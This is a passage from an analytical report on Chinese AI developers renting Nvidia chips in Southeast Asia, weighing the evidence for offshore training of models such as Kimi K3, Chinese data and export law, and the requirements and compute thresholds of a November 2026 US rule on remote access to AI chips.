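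On July 22, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan 2026, *White House*). The GB300 belongs to the Blackwell line.

Acquiring the servers without a license would have broken the export rules, but renting time on someone else's GB300s in Thailand was still generally lawful in July 2026. Stan's article presents both as violations. Two weeks later, in an article about the BIS review that followed, Stanciuc wrote that remote access was not illegal.

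Kratsios is the most senior named source in any of these cases, and he may have had intelligence that he could not publish. But he said "likely", referred to Moonshot's models in general, and did not identify the other party in Thailand. Stanciuc adds that the White House had not coordinated the post with the Commerce Department, which enforces the rules. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. OODA Loop, a technology news site, later wrote that Kratsios had said Moonshot trained K3 at a data center in Thailand, which is a considerably stronger claim than he made.

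Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model by training K3 partly on Fable's answers. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that the administration believes this happened on a large scale. If it did, some of K3's ability came from American models, so its benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much Moonshot gained from any particular set of chips.

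Other reports point to different clusters. Three people told The Information that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells, which supports Kratsios on the type of chip. Its report, *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model*, also says that Moonshot wanted more Blackwells for a much larger successor, K4. But *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) says that, according to The Information's sources, Moonshot had used Blackwell data centers belonging to two Chinese companies, apparently inside China. The United States does not allow Blackwell sales to Chinese companies, so chips in such data centers would normally have arrived through diversion, and limits on renting in Thailand would not have applied to them.

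In another account, reported by Bloomberg and summarized by The Next Web, Moonshot trained K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips from the cloud business of Alibaba, one of its investors. People familiar with the matter said the chips were H200s, an improved version of the H100. Alibaba disputed the type of chip but not the deal.

The type of chip matters because the H200 had become legal to sell to China under license. The Decoder reports that in January 2026 Beijing approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. If Alibaba's cluster was in China and used some of those chips, Moonshot did most of the work on K3 there with legal hardware. But Alibaba reportedly also leases data centers in Southeast Asia, so its cloud could have supplied the chips from there.

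These accounts can all be true. A developer might run experiments in Thailand, do the long training run on Alibaba's chips and use a borrowed Blackwell cluster for the final adjustments. In all of them, Moonshot used Nvidia chips, but they don't establish that it needed chips in a third country to produce K3. The claim about Thailand is the least detailed.

An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwells in Jakarta would have a little over a quarter of the arithmetic capacity of the 20,000-chip cluster that Bloomberg describes. Tan's dismissal of a cluster the size of INF Tech's may hold for the biggest American models, but it looks too strong if the standard is Kimi K3, unless Moonshot used far more hardware than those 20,000 chips. By the same measure, ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster would have about four and a half times the capacity of Moonshot's.

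Moonshot's more recent search for chips seems to be partly about inference. It stopped accepting new subscribers within days of releasing K3 because demand exceeded its serving capacity, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). In early November, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described an attempt to rent Nvidia chips from specialist cloud companies in Europe. Moonshot mainly wanted inference capacity but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

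Later that month, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia after Washington announced the new rule, according to two people cited in The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. This is an early sign that the rule can stop a transaction. How much the loss hurt Moonshot depends on whether the chips were for K4 or for subscribers, and on where the company finds replacements.

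### Models trained at home

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company behind the R1 model, is the main exception in the Financial Times report. People familiar with the company said it trained its models in China. It had built a large cluster of Nvidia chips before the US bans took effect, and it was working with Huawei to improve Chinese chips for AI training. Huawei had a team of engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters.

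So a Chinese developer could join the leaders without renting in Southeast Asia, at least if it had bought enough chips early, which counts against the idea that third-country data centers are indispensable. But DeepSeek is less of a success for domestic hardware than this suggests. According to The Decoder, The Information reported in late 2025 that DeepSeek was training on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips, which had gone to data centers in Southeast Asia before they were shipped to China. If so, DeepSeek still depended on the region, but as a source of chips to take home, and a limit on renting has no effect on that.

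Kimi K2, the predecessor of K3, also suggests that Chinese companies can train strong models without using chips in a third country. Moonshot trained K2 on Nvidia's H800, according to InfoQ (2025), and Chinese companies could lawfully buy H800s at home until late 2023. Moonshot did not say where the K2 cluster was.

These cases suggest that offshore training was most valuable to companies without a large stockpile of chips, and between April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20, and January 2026, when Beijing approved large imports of the H200. During that period, a Chinese developer that needed many new Nvidia chips had few lawful alternatives to renting. Since then, the main lawful reason to go abroad has been access to Blackwell chips.

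### How much the evidence can bear

The strongest evidence is that Chinese companies rent advanced chips in Southeast Asia. It includes on-record statements from Aolani and Nvidia, a named investor in a Malaysian server fund, and a detailed account of a supply chain from California to Jakarta. Almost no one who knows the business denies that this renting happens. The trade was lawful, so companies had little reason to deny it, and their comments tend to defend it.

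Documents add only limited evidence. The registry entry in Kuala Lumpur shows who directed a company, but not what its servers computed. Financing documents can reveal more, but they can also be disputed. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes records of a deal worth 432 million yuan ($64.8 million) for 32 servers with Blackwell-generation B300 chips in the Chinese city of Qingyang. Moonshot said that the documents were inaccurate and that it had no relationship with the servers' owner, whose website describes it as a drone distributor. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Even if the original records were accurate, they would be evidence of renting inside China at about 350 percent above the going American price, which is a different problem from renting in Malaysia.

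Officials have said little about specific cases. Kratsios made one hedged allegation about Thailand, and Malaysia's trade ministry announced an inquiry. Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under Biden, told Huang and Lin that officials had been "consistently concerned" about remote access. Her remark shows that the government took the possibility seriously, but it doesn't identify a specific case.

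The claim that Chinese companies train leading models abroad therefore rests mostly on anonymous sources, especially the two people who spoke to the Financial Times. These two had direct knowledge, and their account fits what is known about ByteDance's H100 lease in Malaysia, which began nine months before the Financial Times article. But later articles that mention Qwen and Doubao mostly repeat that article, so they add little evidence.

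| Case | Renting abroad | Training abroad | A leading model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard drives, Malaysia | Strong: people involved and a registry document | Strong, from the same people | Unknown, since the developer and model are unnamed |
| Qwen and Doubao, Southeast Asia | Good: two anonymous people and a local operator | Moderate: the same two people | Yes, if they are right |
| ByteDance and Aolani, Malaysia | Strong for the H100 lease; the 36,000 Blackwells were a plan | Plausible, as research was one stated purpose | Not shown; serving foreign users was another purpose |
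| INF Tech, Indonesia | Strong: named companies and a traced supply chain | Good, for finance and science | No sign of it |
| Moonshot, Thailand | Moderate: a named official without published proof | Weak: "likely" | Not shown for Kimi K3 |
| DeepSeek | None reported | None reported; it trains in China | Yes, but at home |

Chinese companies have very likely trained models on rented chips in Southeast Asia. Alibaba and ByteDance likely did part of the training of their leading models there, though this is less certain. No public evidence shows how large that part was, or that any leading Chinese model could not have been built without training there.

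## Why China may prefer chips at home

A chip rented in Johor, Malaysia, belongs to someone else and is subject to foreign law. If that makes it a poor substitute for a chip in Shanghai, the controls on direct sales were achieving much of their purpose even while renting was lawful, and limits on renting add little. The argument that rented chips are a poor substitute rests on China's data laws, its military's needs, the risk of losing access, and Beijing's wish to build its own chip industry. A chatbot company and the military have different needs and won't give these reasons equal weight, and the Chinese government's priorities may differ from both.

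### What Chinese data law keeps at home

China's Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law restrict outbound transfers only of personal information and "important data", as Geopolitechs' *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy* explains. Other data can leave freely. In writing about offshore training, Tom's Hardware said that private data "still cannot leave China", which is more absolute than the law.

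Personal information is anything recorded about an identifiable person, unless the company has anonymized it. Important data is defined more loosely, as data whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy or public health. European negotiators complain that this definition is still too vague for companies to know what they may send, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data*. Since 2024, however, companies have been able to treat their data as not "important" unless a regulator has told them, or announced publicly, that it is.

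What a company must do depends on the data and the number of people it describes in a calendar year:

- Important data needs a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, whatever the amount.
- Personal information on a million people or more needs the same assessment. For sensitive information, such as health records, the threshold is 10,000 people.
- Smaller transfers need a standard contract with the recipient or an official certification. Before applying for certification, the company must notify the people concerned, get their separate consent and assess the risks, according to Xinhua's *China improves regulations on personal information outbound transfer* (2025).
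- Transfers covering fewer than 100,000 people, with nothing sensitive in them, are exempt, as the consultancy Asia Growth Partners notes.

A stricter rule generally requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal information and important data in China, according to Chambers' *Information Technology 2026* (2026).

These rules do little to restrict most of the data used for a language model's initial training. That data is largely public web pages, books and computer code, and a developer with a cluster in Malaysia can download much of it there instead of sending it from China. But web pages contain names and biographies, so a strict regulator might count a large collection copied from a server in Beijing as personal information on millions of people. Developers can lower that risk by removing the names or collecting the text abroad.

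The rules restrict data from a developer's own services and clients more tightly. Records of Chinese users' questions to a chatbot are useful for improving the next version's answers, but they are personal information if the company can link them to an account. Hospital records are even harder to move. To train on them abroad, a provider must satisfy both the transfer rules and separate AI rules on consent, data quality and security, according to the Atlantic Council (2026), a think tank. Detailed maps and recordings from cars may count as important data.

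A developer can't avoid the rules by leaving the data on a server in China and letting the offshore cluster read it over a network. Under the guidelines for the car industry, accessing data stored in China from abroad counts as a cross-border transfer, according to Mondaq. Regulators have enforced the general rules, penalizing a well-known multinational that sent customers' information to its overseas headquarters without using an approved route, obtaining separate consent or encrypting the data, the legal publisher Conventus Law reports.

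Companies adapt by keeping the later rounds of training, which use Chinese users' data, in China. These rounds usually need far less computation, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. If a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens and then adjusts it on one billion tokens of private records, the second job takes about one fifteen-thousandth as much computation as the first, and a modest cluster in China can handle it.

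Some newer methods require much more computing power in the later rounds of training, because the model has to generate and test huge numbers of its own answers. But the problems it works on are often in mathematics or programming, so they contain no personal data and can leave China freely. Data law therefore does little to stop a leading general-purpose model from being trained offshore, though it makes offshore training less convenient and may rule out some projects in medicine or finance.

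### Secret work on someone else's machines

Military work is different because the customer has to keep the task itself secret. A company can encrypt data in transit and on the data center's disks, but a chip normally has to work on decrypted data, so whoever controls the server can read it. Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, but Tan points out that they have the technical ability to.

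Since the H100, Nvidia has offered a mode called confidential computing, in which the chip protects data even from the server's owner and the customer can check that the protection is on. The operator can still see when the machines are busy, how much electricity they use and how much data goes in and out, and can still switch them off. The customer also has to trust a security system designed by an American company. The Chinese military would probably not accept these risks for targeting data or war plans. China's state secrets law also forbids connecting a computer that holds such material to the internet without approved safeguards.

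Tan notes that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions need hardware on site, so remote chips would not work for them. But he considers cloud computing more than sufficient for training frontier models and analyzing intelligence.

Public purchasing records suggest that China's military wants its own hardware. In *Silicon Twist* (2022), Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu of Georgetown University examined 24 contracts that military units and state-owned defense companies had awarded in 2020. They identified 97 AI chips, nearly all American-designed, and found no orders for high-end Chinese ones. The study predates the October 2022 controls, but Reuters reported in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies, universities and state institutes had kept buying small numbers of restricted Nvidia chips after the controls began. Harbin Institute of Technology, which the United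 States had put on the Entity List, bought six A100s, the model before the H100, to train a neural network.

Six chips are enough for a research project but far too few to train a frontier model. The records therefore show a military buying hardware on a small scale to use on its own premises. They are a poor basis for estimating its total purchases, since a military would not advertise the most sensitive ones.

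By late 2025, military contractors were increasingly claiming to use only Chinese-made hardware, such as Huawei's AI chips, according to Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank. He based this assessment, which he gave to Reuters, on several hundred tenders from that year. Some of the claims may be exaggerated, since contractors have an obvious reason to tell the Chinese military that their equipment is Chinese. Still, the claims indicate that the military prefers its contractors to use Chinese hardware rather than, for example, Nvidia chips rented in Malaysia.

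The secrecy argument applies less clearly to bodies that are close to the state but not part of the military. Tan writes that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. Such entities can include universities, and a university may do defense research on its own machines but rent chips for open research, which the secrecy argument does not cover.

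### Ninety days' notice

The November 2026 rule shows the danger of depending on rented chips. It took effect three days after BIS issued it. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that data centers already serving Chinese customers above the rule's size threshold got 90 days to obtain a license. Tan had written in May that Chinese customers had reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity under five- to seven-year contracts. A company that had planned its computing until 2032 could therefore lose its supplier within three months.

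A chip in Shanghai is harder for the US government to take away than one rented abroad. It can refuse to sell China more chips, but those already installed keep running. Some Chinese officials are not sure even of that. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. Whether or not the suspicion was sincere, it is a reason to prefer Chinese-made chips to American chips installed in China.

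The harm from a sudden closure depends on what the cluster is being used for. Developers regularly save copies of the weights during a long training run. If the cluster becomes unavailable, they lose the work since the last copy and the time it takes to find another cluster, which could be months, but they still have the model. A service that answers users' questions from the same cluster goes down at once unless the company has spare chips elsewhere.

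Cutting off access also exposes the United States to retaliation. When it extended its export controls to subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, China responded with sweeping limits on rare earth exports, and both sides then suspended their measures for a year. Tan notes that China makes 93 percent of the world's rare earth magnets, which the American defense industry needs. A Chinese developer might reasonably have thought that the threat of these limits protected its lease, but it has less reason to think so after November 2026, when the suspensions are due to end.

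The day after BIS issued the new rule, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). This is weak evidence that Beijing values offshore access, because it objects to most American export controls, including those on goods it is trying to replace.

The risk of losing access is a good reason for a company to own chips if it can, but a weaker reason to refuse rented ones. A developer that fears losing access next year may prefer to train as much as possible on rented chips this year, because it keeps the model weights after access ends.

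### Beijing's push for Chinese chips

Beijing wants Chinese AI to run on Chinese chips. That would protect developers from American controls and give Huawei and its rivals the sales they need to fund better products. The government has banned foreign AI chips from data centers that receive state funding, Tom's Hardware reports. When Washington said in December 2025 that it would allow sales of the H200, Chinese authorities asked large technology companies to consider domestic chips first, according to Asia Times. They later approved some H200 imports, so the request was not a general ban.

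Beijing's pressure to use domestic chips applies mainly to chips inside China, so offshore renting won't necessarily decline on its own. A company that wants Nvidia hardware for a difficult training run, and would rather not ask Beijing for permission to import it, can rent abroad. Asia Times lists Beijing's preference for domestic chips among the reasons many Chinese companies have looked for Nvidia chips in Singapore and Johor.

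Renting may even make it easier for Beijing to keep American chips out of domestic data centers. That policy would do serious harm if it left Alibaba and ByteDance without chips good enough for training. If they can train in Johor and serve Chinese users on Huawei chips, Beijing can support Huawei without holding back China's best developers. Tan similarly says that remote access helps Beijing feel less dependent on physical chips from the United States.

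Restricting rentals could therefore lead Beijing to let in more American chips, which would give Washington the bargaining power that supporters of the restrictions hope for. Beijing might instead speed up the effort to replace those chips, which Tan lists among the arguments against cloud controls.

### The October 2026 draft controls

China has also begun to control what its companies take abroad. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry (2026) proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The ministry took comments until November 15. Since the announcement, exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies, including those already under way.

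According to Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site, the proposal would ban some systems outright, including models trained on China's "core data" (the most sensitive class under the Data Security Law) and high-performance agents built mainly for defense, critical infrastructure or core government work. The ban on core-data models would extend the logic of data law from a data set to the model weights trained on it.

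Other technologies would need a license. The ministry's test is whether a restricted technology moves out of China. Installing a restricted model on servers overseas would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface would not, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt.

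This was less of a change than it seemed. In April, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun had warned that giving a foreign entity the weights of a model trained in China might already count as a technology export (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). They wrote in *AI 企业出海（三）*, a guide for AI companies expanding abroad, that regulators were paying less attention to whether a physical copy crossed the border and more to whether a foreign party gained the capability.

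The most important part of the draft for offshore computing may be an exception that would grant automatic licenses to Chinese companies that build and operate their own computing centers abroad. Companies that deploy restricted models on their own overseas cloud, or in other settings where the risk is relatively controllable, would also receive them. The ministry's spokesperson said that approval for the overseas centers and several other favored activities would be practically immediate (CCTV News, 2026). Beijing evidently doesn't object to Chinese models running abroad as long as a Chinese company controls the machines.

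US rules favor the opposite arrangement, since the headquarters test pushes Chinese companies to rent from foreign owners. The ministry's answers did not address a developer that loads its own training software onto such an owner's servers. The developer could argue that no foreigner obtains the technology, since the operator supplies only the machines, and that the risk is relatively controllable. Regulators might disagree on both points, and a developer would want to know their view before moving its best training methods to Johor.

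In July 2026 Beijing was considering export controls on training data as well as on models and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), which relied on a Financial Times report. A broad limit on exporting training data would have directly restricted offshore training, but the October announcement listed no such category for AI. Export controls also don't apply when a model is brought back to China from Malaysia, because the technology is entering the country.

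The draft seems aimed more at foreigners who might acquire Chinese technology than at Chinese companies that train abroad. Officials were also accommodating early on. By October 22, six days after the announcement, DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

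### The weights come home

Suppose the Chinese military never rents a chip abroad, but Alibaba trains a general model in Malaysia using public text and no secret software. The weights go back to China, where a military laboratory copies them to its closed network, fine-tunes the model on classified documents and uses it. The Malaysian operator has seen none of the military's work and could not have prevented it.

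The secrecy argument fails in this case because the secrets are confined to a stage that needs few chips, not the one that needs thousands. Even a very large model fits on a small cluster. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, and five eight-chip H100 servers have enough combined memory to hold them. Adjusting all the weights would take several times more memory, but some methods adjust only a small part of them.

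The laboratory may not need Alibaba's cooperation either, because Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download.

Military bodies have taken an interest in these models. In October 2025, Reuters reported from a review of tenders, patents and research papers that a dozen military tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek's models. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek and could drive itself on support missions at 50 kilometers an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had evaluated 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and that human planners would need 48 hours. In June 2025, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly supporting Chinese military and intelligence operations.

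This evidence shows that people are using commercial models in military projects, but it does not prove that DeepSeek has improved the Chinese military's performance. A tender shows only what a military unit hopes to buy, and arms makers and researchers like to advertise their products.

The connection to offshore training is weaker. DeepSeek's model appears most often in these reports, and DeepSeek is the leading developer that reportedly trains in China. Reuters found only one tender that mentioned Qwen, which Alibaba reportedly trained partly in Southeast Asia. The public record therefore has good examples of commercial weights reaching military projects and of models trained abroad, but hardly any clear case of both.

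If Alibaba had been unable to train abroad, the laboratory could still have downloaded DeepSeek's model or an American one. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on Llama, a model that Meta had published. Offshore training therefore helps the military only to the extent that it produces a better model than the military could otherwise get. That gain could be small in a year when several strong models are free to download, and large if offshore clusters let a Chinese developer reach a capability that nobody else has released.

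### Four kinds of work

Whether an offshore chip can replace one at home depends on the job.

| Work | Can offshore chips do it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Training a general model | Yes | Sudden loss of the cluster |
| Inference for users in China | Technically, but they suit it badly | Every question may export personal information |
| Inference for users abroad | Yes, often better than chips in China | Beijing's draft controls on deploying restricted models |
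| Military use | Not for secret work, though the military can use weights trained there | Inspection and shutdown by foreigners |

Training suffers least from being done on a distant cluster. No user is waiting for an immediate answer, so the distance from Beijing hardly matters, and the developer can end the lease once the weights are finished. But a developer with enough equally good chips at home would probably still use those, because its engineers could make late changes to the data without flying out more hard drives.

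Inference for Chinese users makes much less sense offshore. People tell chatbots about their health, money and families, and a popular service would soon pass the threshold of a million people, or the lower one for sensitive information, above which sending personal data abroad requires a security assessment. The service could avoid that assessment by running inference in China, where weaker chips can handle the work, so it has little incentive to go abroad. Distance is a minor problem, since a signal through a direct cable would take only about 40 milliseconds to travel from Shanghai to Singapore and back.

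Chinese developers have more reason to use chips abroad when they serve users in Jakarta or São Paulo. Those users' data did not originate in China, the servers can be near them, and they may be more willing to trust a service that keeps their data out of China. Beijing's draft complicates this if a developer considers its best model a restricted technology. The developer could serve foreigners from China without an export license, or from its own overseas cloud with an automatic one. It is less clear how the draft would treat a cluster rented from a Malaysian company, although the exemption for published models would cover many of the models that Chinese companies now offer.

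The Chinese military has strong reasons to keep its data, its adjusted models and its daily operations on hardware it controls, and its weapons in the field must run on such hardware. Those reasons don't apply when a commercial developer trains a model on public text, and this initial training is the stage that needs the most advanced chips.

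## What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS aimed the November 2026 rule at the large clusters needed for initial training. The rule created two separate license requirements. One covers chips for foreign data centers that give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The other covers shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, almost regardless of who will use them.

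The rule is 132 pages long (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS issued it on November 16 without the usual advance notice and comment, citing its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. It is an interim final rule, so it binds people before BIS takes comments. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027, so BIS could still revise the details.

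BIS attributes the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this was the first BIS rule they had seen that BIS had not written. The rule uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI because of an executive order.

### Chips for data centers with Chinese customers

The first requirement is in a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. A supplier needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if:

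- the chips will go into a data center, in whatever country,
- the data center will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP of computing power, directly or indirectly, to or for companies that meet the headquarters test for Macau or a D:5 country, and
- the supplier knows this at the time of the transaction, or has reason to know it.

According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement also covers servers containing the chips, as well as related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory beside an AI chip).

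The restriction depends on the customer's home country, wherever the data center is. The new section therefore covers data centers in places like Japan, where a cloud provider agreed to rent Tencent 15,000 B200 chips. Nvidia needs a license to ship more chips for that contract if it knows what they are for. Johnson describes the restriction as applying to data centers in arms-embargoed countries, but older controls already covered shipments to those countries. The arms-embargo list, Country Group D:5, contains more than 20 countries, so the same rule applies if the customer is Iranian or Cuban.

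The words "directly or indirectly" and "to or for" cover computing time provided through intermediaries. If a broker in Singapore rents 2,000 H100s and passes the computing time on to a developer in Shanghai, the data center is still providing it to the developer under the rule. BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

BIS will review applications case by case, so section 744.24 is a license requirement, not a ban. This is more lenient than the policy for Chinese companies that want to own the chips. Under the policy BIS published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, exports to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country face a presumption of denial, even if the company will use the chips elsewhere. A Shanghai company that orders 1,000 H100s for its own building in Johor should therefore expect a refusal, but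 if it rents the same number from the Malaysian company next door, the Malaysian company has a chance of approval.

That difference is defensible, because a rented chip stays with an owner who can switch it off. But it makes the rule's strictness depend on decisions BIS has not yet made. If BIS approved most applications, the rule would mainly help the US government track who was renting which chips.

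### Which chips count together

Adding up the TPP of the chips is simple. It is harder to decide which chips belong in the sum.

BIS counts the capacity at a single data center or across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator has three buildings in Johor, each with 400 H100s for a Chinese customer. Each building supplies about 6.3 million TPP, well under the threshold. If the buildings are linked, the total is 19 million, and the operator needs a license.

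Most cloud companies connect their sites, if only for backup, so many will have trouble deciding whether theirs form a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers. It also expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be key issues in the public comments.

It is also unclear whether operators must add up the computing power they supply to different customers, because BIS refers to computing power for "companies" in one place and for "an entity" in another. If an operator rents 300 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese companies, it supplies over 14 million TPP in total but less than 5 million to each. A cautious operator would use the total.

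A developer might also rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators, none of which would pass the threshold alone. The developer could then try to connect the clusters with its own software, with some loss of speed, and lawyers could argue over whether that made the data centers linked.

### What 12 million TPP can do

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold. The threshold is one sixty-sixth of the 790 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed many countries.

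It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. The figures below use Nvidia's published peak speeds without sparsity. The GB200 and GB300 entries are for the Blackwell chips in Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | Bit length | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 334 |
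| GB200 | 5,000 | 8 | 40,000 | 301 |
| GB300 | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 201 |

The GB300 is about as fast as the GB200 on 8-bit numbers, but it has a higher TPP because the formula takes the highest result. Nvidia greatly increased the GB300's speed on 4-bit numbers, which developers use mostly for running models. An operator can therefore supply a third fewer GB300s before it needs a license, even though they may be no faster for many training jobs.

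The clusters in the reported cases are well above the threshold. INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwell chips in Jakarta total about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold. ByteDance's planned 36,000 in Malaysia would total 1.44 billion TPP, or 120 times the threshold.

To see what a developer could train just below the threshold, divide 12 million TPP by eight. The result is 1.5 million trillion, or 1.5 × 10¹⁸, 8-bit operations a second. No training run keeps its chips at peak speed, so suppose this one manages 40 percent. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days:

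1.5 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations

A cluster at the threshold would need an estimated 64 days to train DeepSeek-V3, which was among the best open models in the world when DeepSeek released it in December 2024. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the model uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

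In practice the run would probably take longer, because 40 percent of peak speed is optimistic for 8-bit training. DeepSeek reported using 2.664 million H800 chip-hours for its main run, which works out to about 17 percent of the 8-bit peak. The H800 does this arithmetic as fast as the H100, so 758 H100s would need 146 days at the same efficiency. A Chinese developer could therefore rent just under the threshold, without anyone needing a license under section 744.24, and repeat the main training run of a leading 2024 model in about two to five months.

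A cluster at the threshold would be too slow to train a leading 2026 model. If Bloomberg's account of Kimi K3 is right, Moonshot trained it on 20,000 H200s, which have a total of about 317 million TPP, or 26 times the threshold. If that run took two months, a cluster at the threshold would take more than four years, and the model would be badly out of date by then.

The threshold therefore looks low enough to stop anyone from training a current frontier model on a single unlicensed cluster. It will become less effective as better training methods let developers train equally capable models with less computation.

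The limit is looser for inference. K3 fits on 40 H100s at one byte per weight, so a company could run 18 copies on 757 H100s. Small developers could also use a cluster of that size to run experiments or fine-tune another developer's published model.

The threshold also doesn't depend on how long the chips are rented, because TPP measures speed. Renting 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company for a weekend exceeds the threshold, but renting it 700 for a year doesn't, even though the longer rental provides 64 times as much computation.

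### Regulating the chip to limit the rental

Selling computing time is still not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule substantially narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it. The rule treats renting out computing time as a restricted use of the chip, so a supplier needs a license to send a chip to someone who will use it that way. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a license for the remote access itself.

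Under the rule, if a Malaysian operator orders 1,000 new H100s and tells the seller they are for a Shanghai developer, the seller must get a license before shipping them. The developer doesn't have to apply for anything.

Chips already in Malaysia are harder to regulate because they don't have to move. For these, BIS relies on the third kind of transaction it controls, the in-country transfer. The Export Control Reform Act defines this as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, so a chip can be transferred without leaving its rack. Suppose an operator in Johor bought its H100s to serve Malaysian banks and later rents 1,000 of them to the Shanghai developer. The use has changed, so BIS requires whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, to get a license. This applies even if the operator had no part in the original export, for example because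 it bought the servers second-hand.

BIS has now defined serving large Chinese customers as a separate end use, and the statute's wording seems broad enough to allow this. An operator might object that its use of the chips has not changed, since it was a cloud company before and still is. The 2009 opinion gives that objection some support, because BIS held then that a provider sends its user no commodity. BIS probably still has the better argument for contracts signed since November 19.

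BIS also closed off an exemption for foreign-made products with little American content. These products normally fall outside US export controls if controlled American parts make up only a small share of their value, usually no more than 25 percent. A manufacturer could therefore, in principle, build controlled American components into a larger foreign-made system and sell it free of US control. Under section 744.24, the components remain controlled after they are built into another product, provided that someone in the supply chain knows about the prohibited use. This probably changes little for ordinary AI servers, because chips make up so much of their price that few would have qualified for the exemption.

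### Ninety days for existing providers

An operator that was already supplying a Chinese customer above the threshold before November 19 needs a license by February 17, 2027 to continue. A pending application isn't enough, so meeting the deadline depends partly on how quickly BIS works.

BIS warns that an operator without a license will "face future export restrictions", which is an oddly indirect threat for a missed deadline. The rule's legal method may explain it. If an operator in Johor continues a contract it signed in 2025, it exports nothing and the chips' use doesn't change, so BIS has no obvious transaction to license. But BIS can refuse the operator's next shipment of chips. That threat is serious for a company planning to expand, but less so for one that already has all the hardware it needs.

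The 90 days apply to services that are already running. Companies with pending chip sales get a separate, much shorter allowance, although Johnson says the 90 days cover them too. According to Morrison Foerster, certain shipments already on their way when the rule took effect can be completed under the old terms within 30 days (by December 19).

### The dispute over past deployments

Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims open to dispute. Those claims concern data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access before November 2026, when most of the industry believed that such access needed no license.

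The disagreement is probably about the word "for" in the headquarters test. Most lawyers read it as covering only a company acquiring the chips. But if a Malaysian operator buys 1,000 H100s because a Shanghai developer has promised to rent them, one could also say the chips are for the developer. On that reading, the shipment needed a license all along, and the operator and its supplier may have broken the law.

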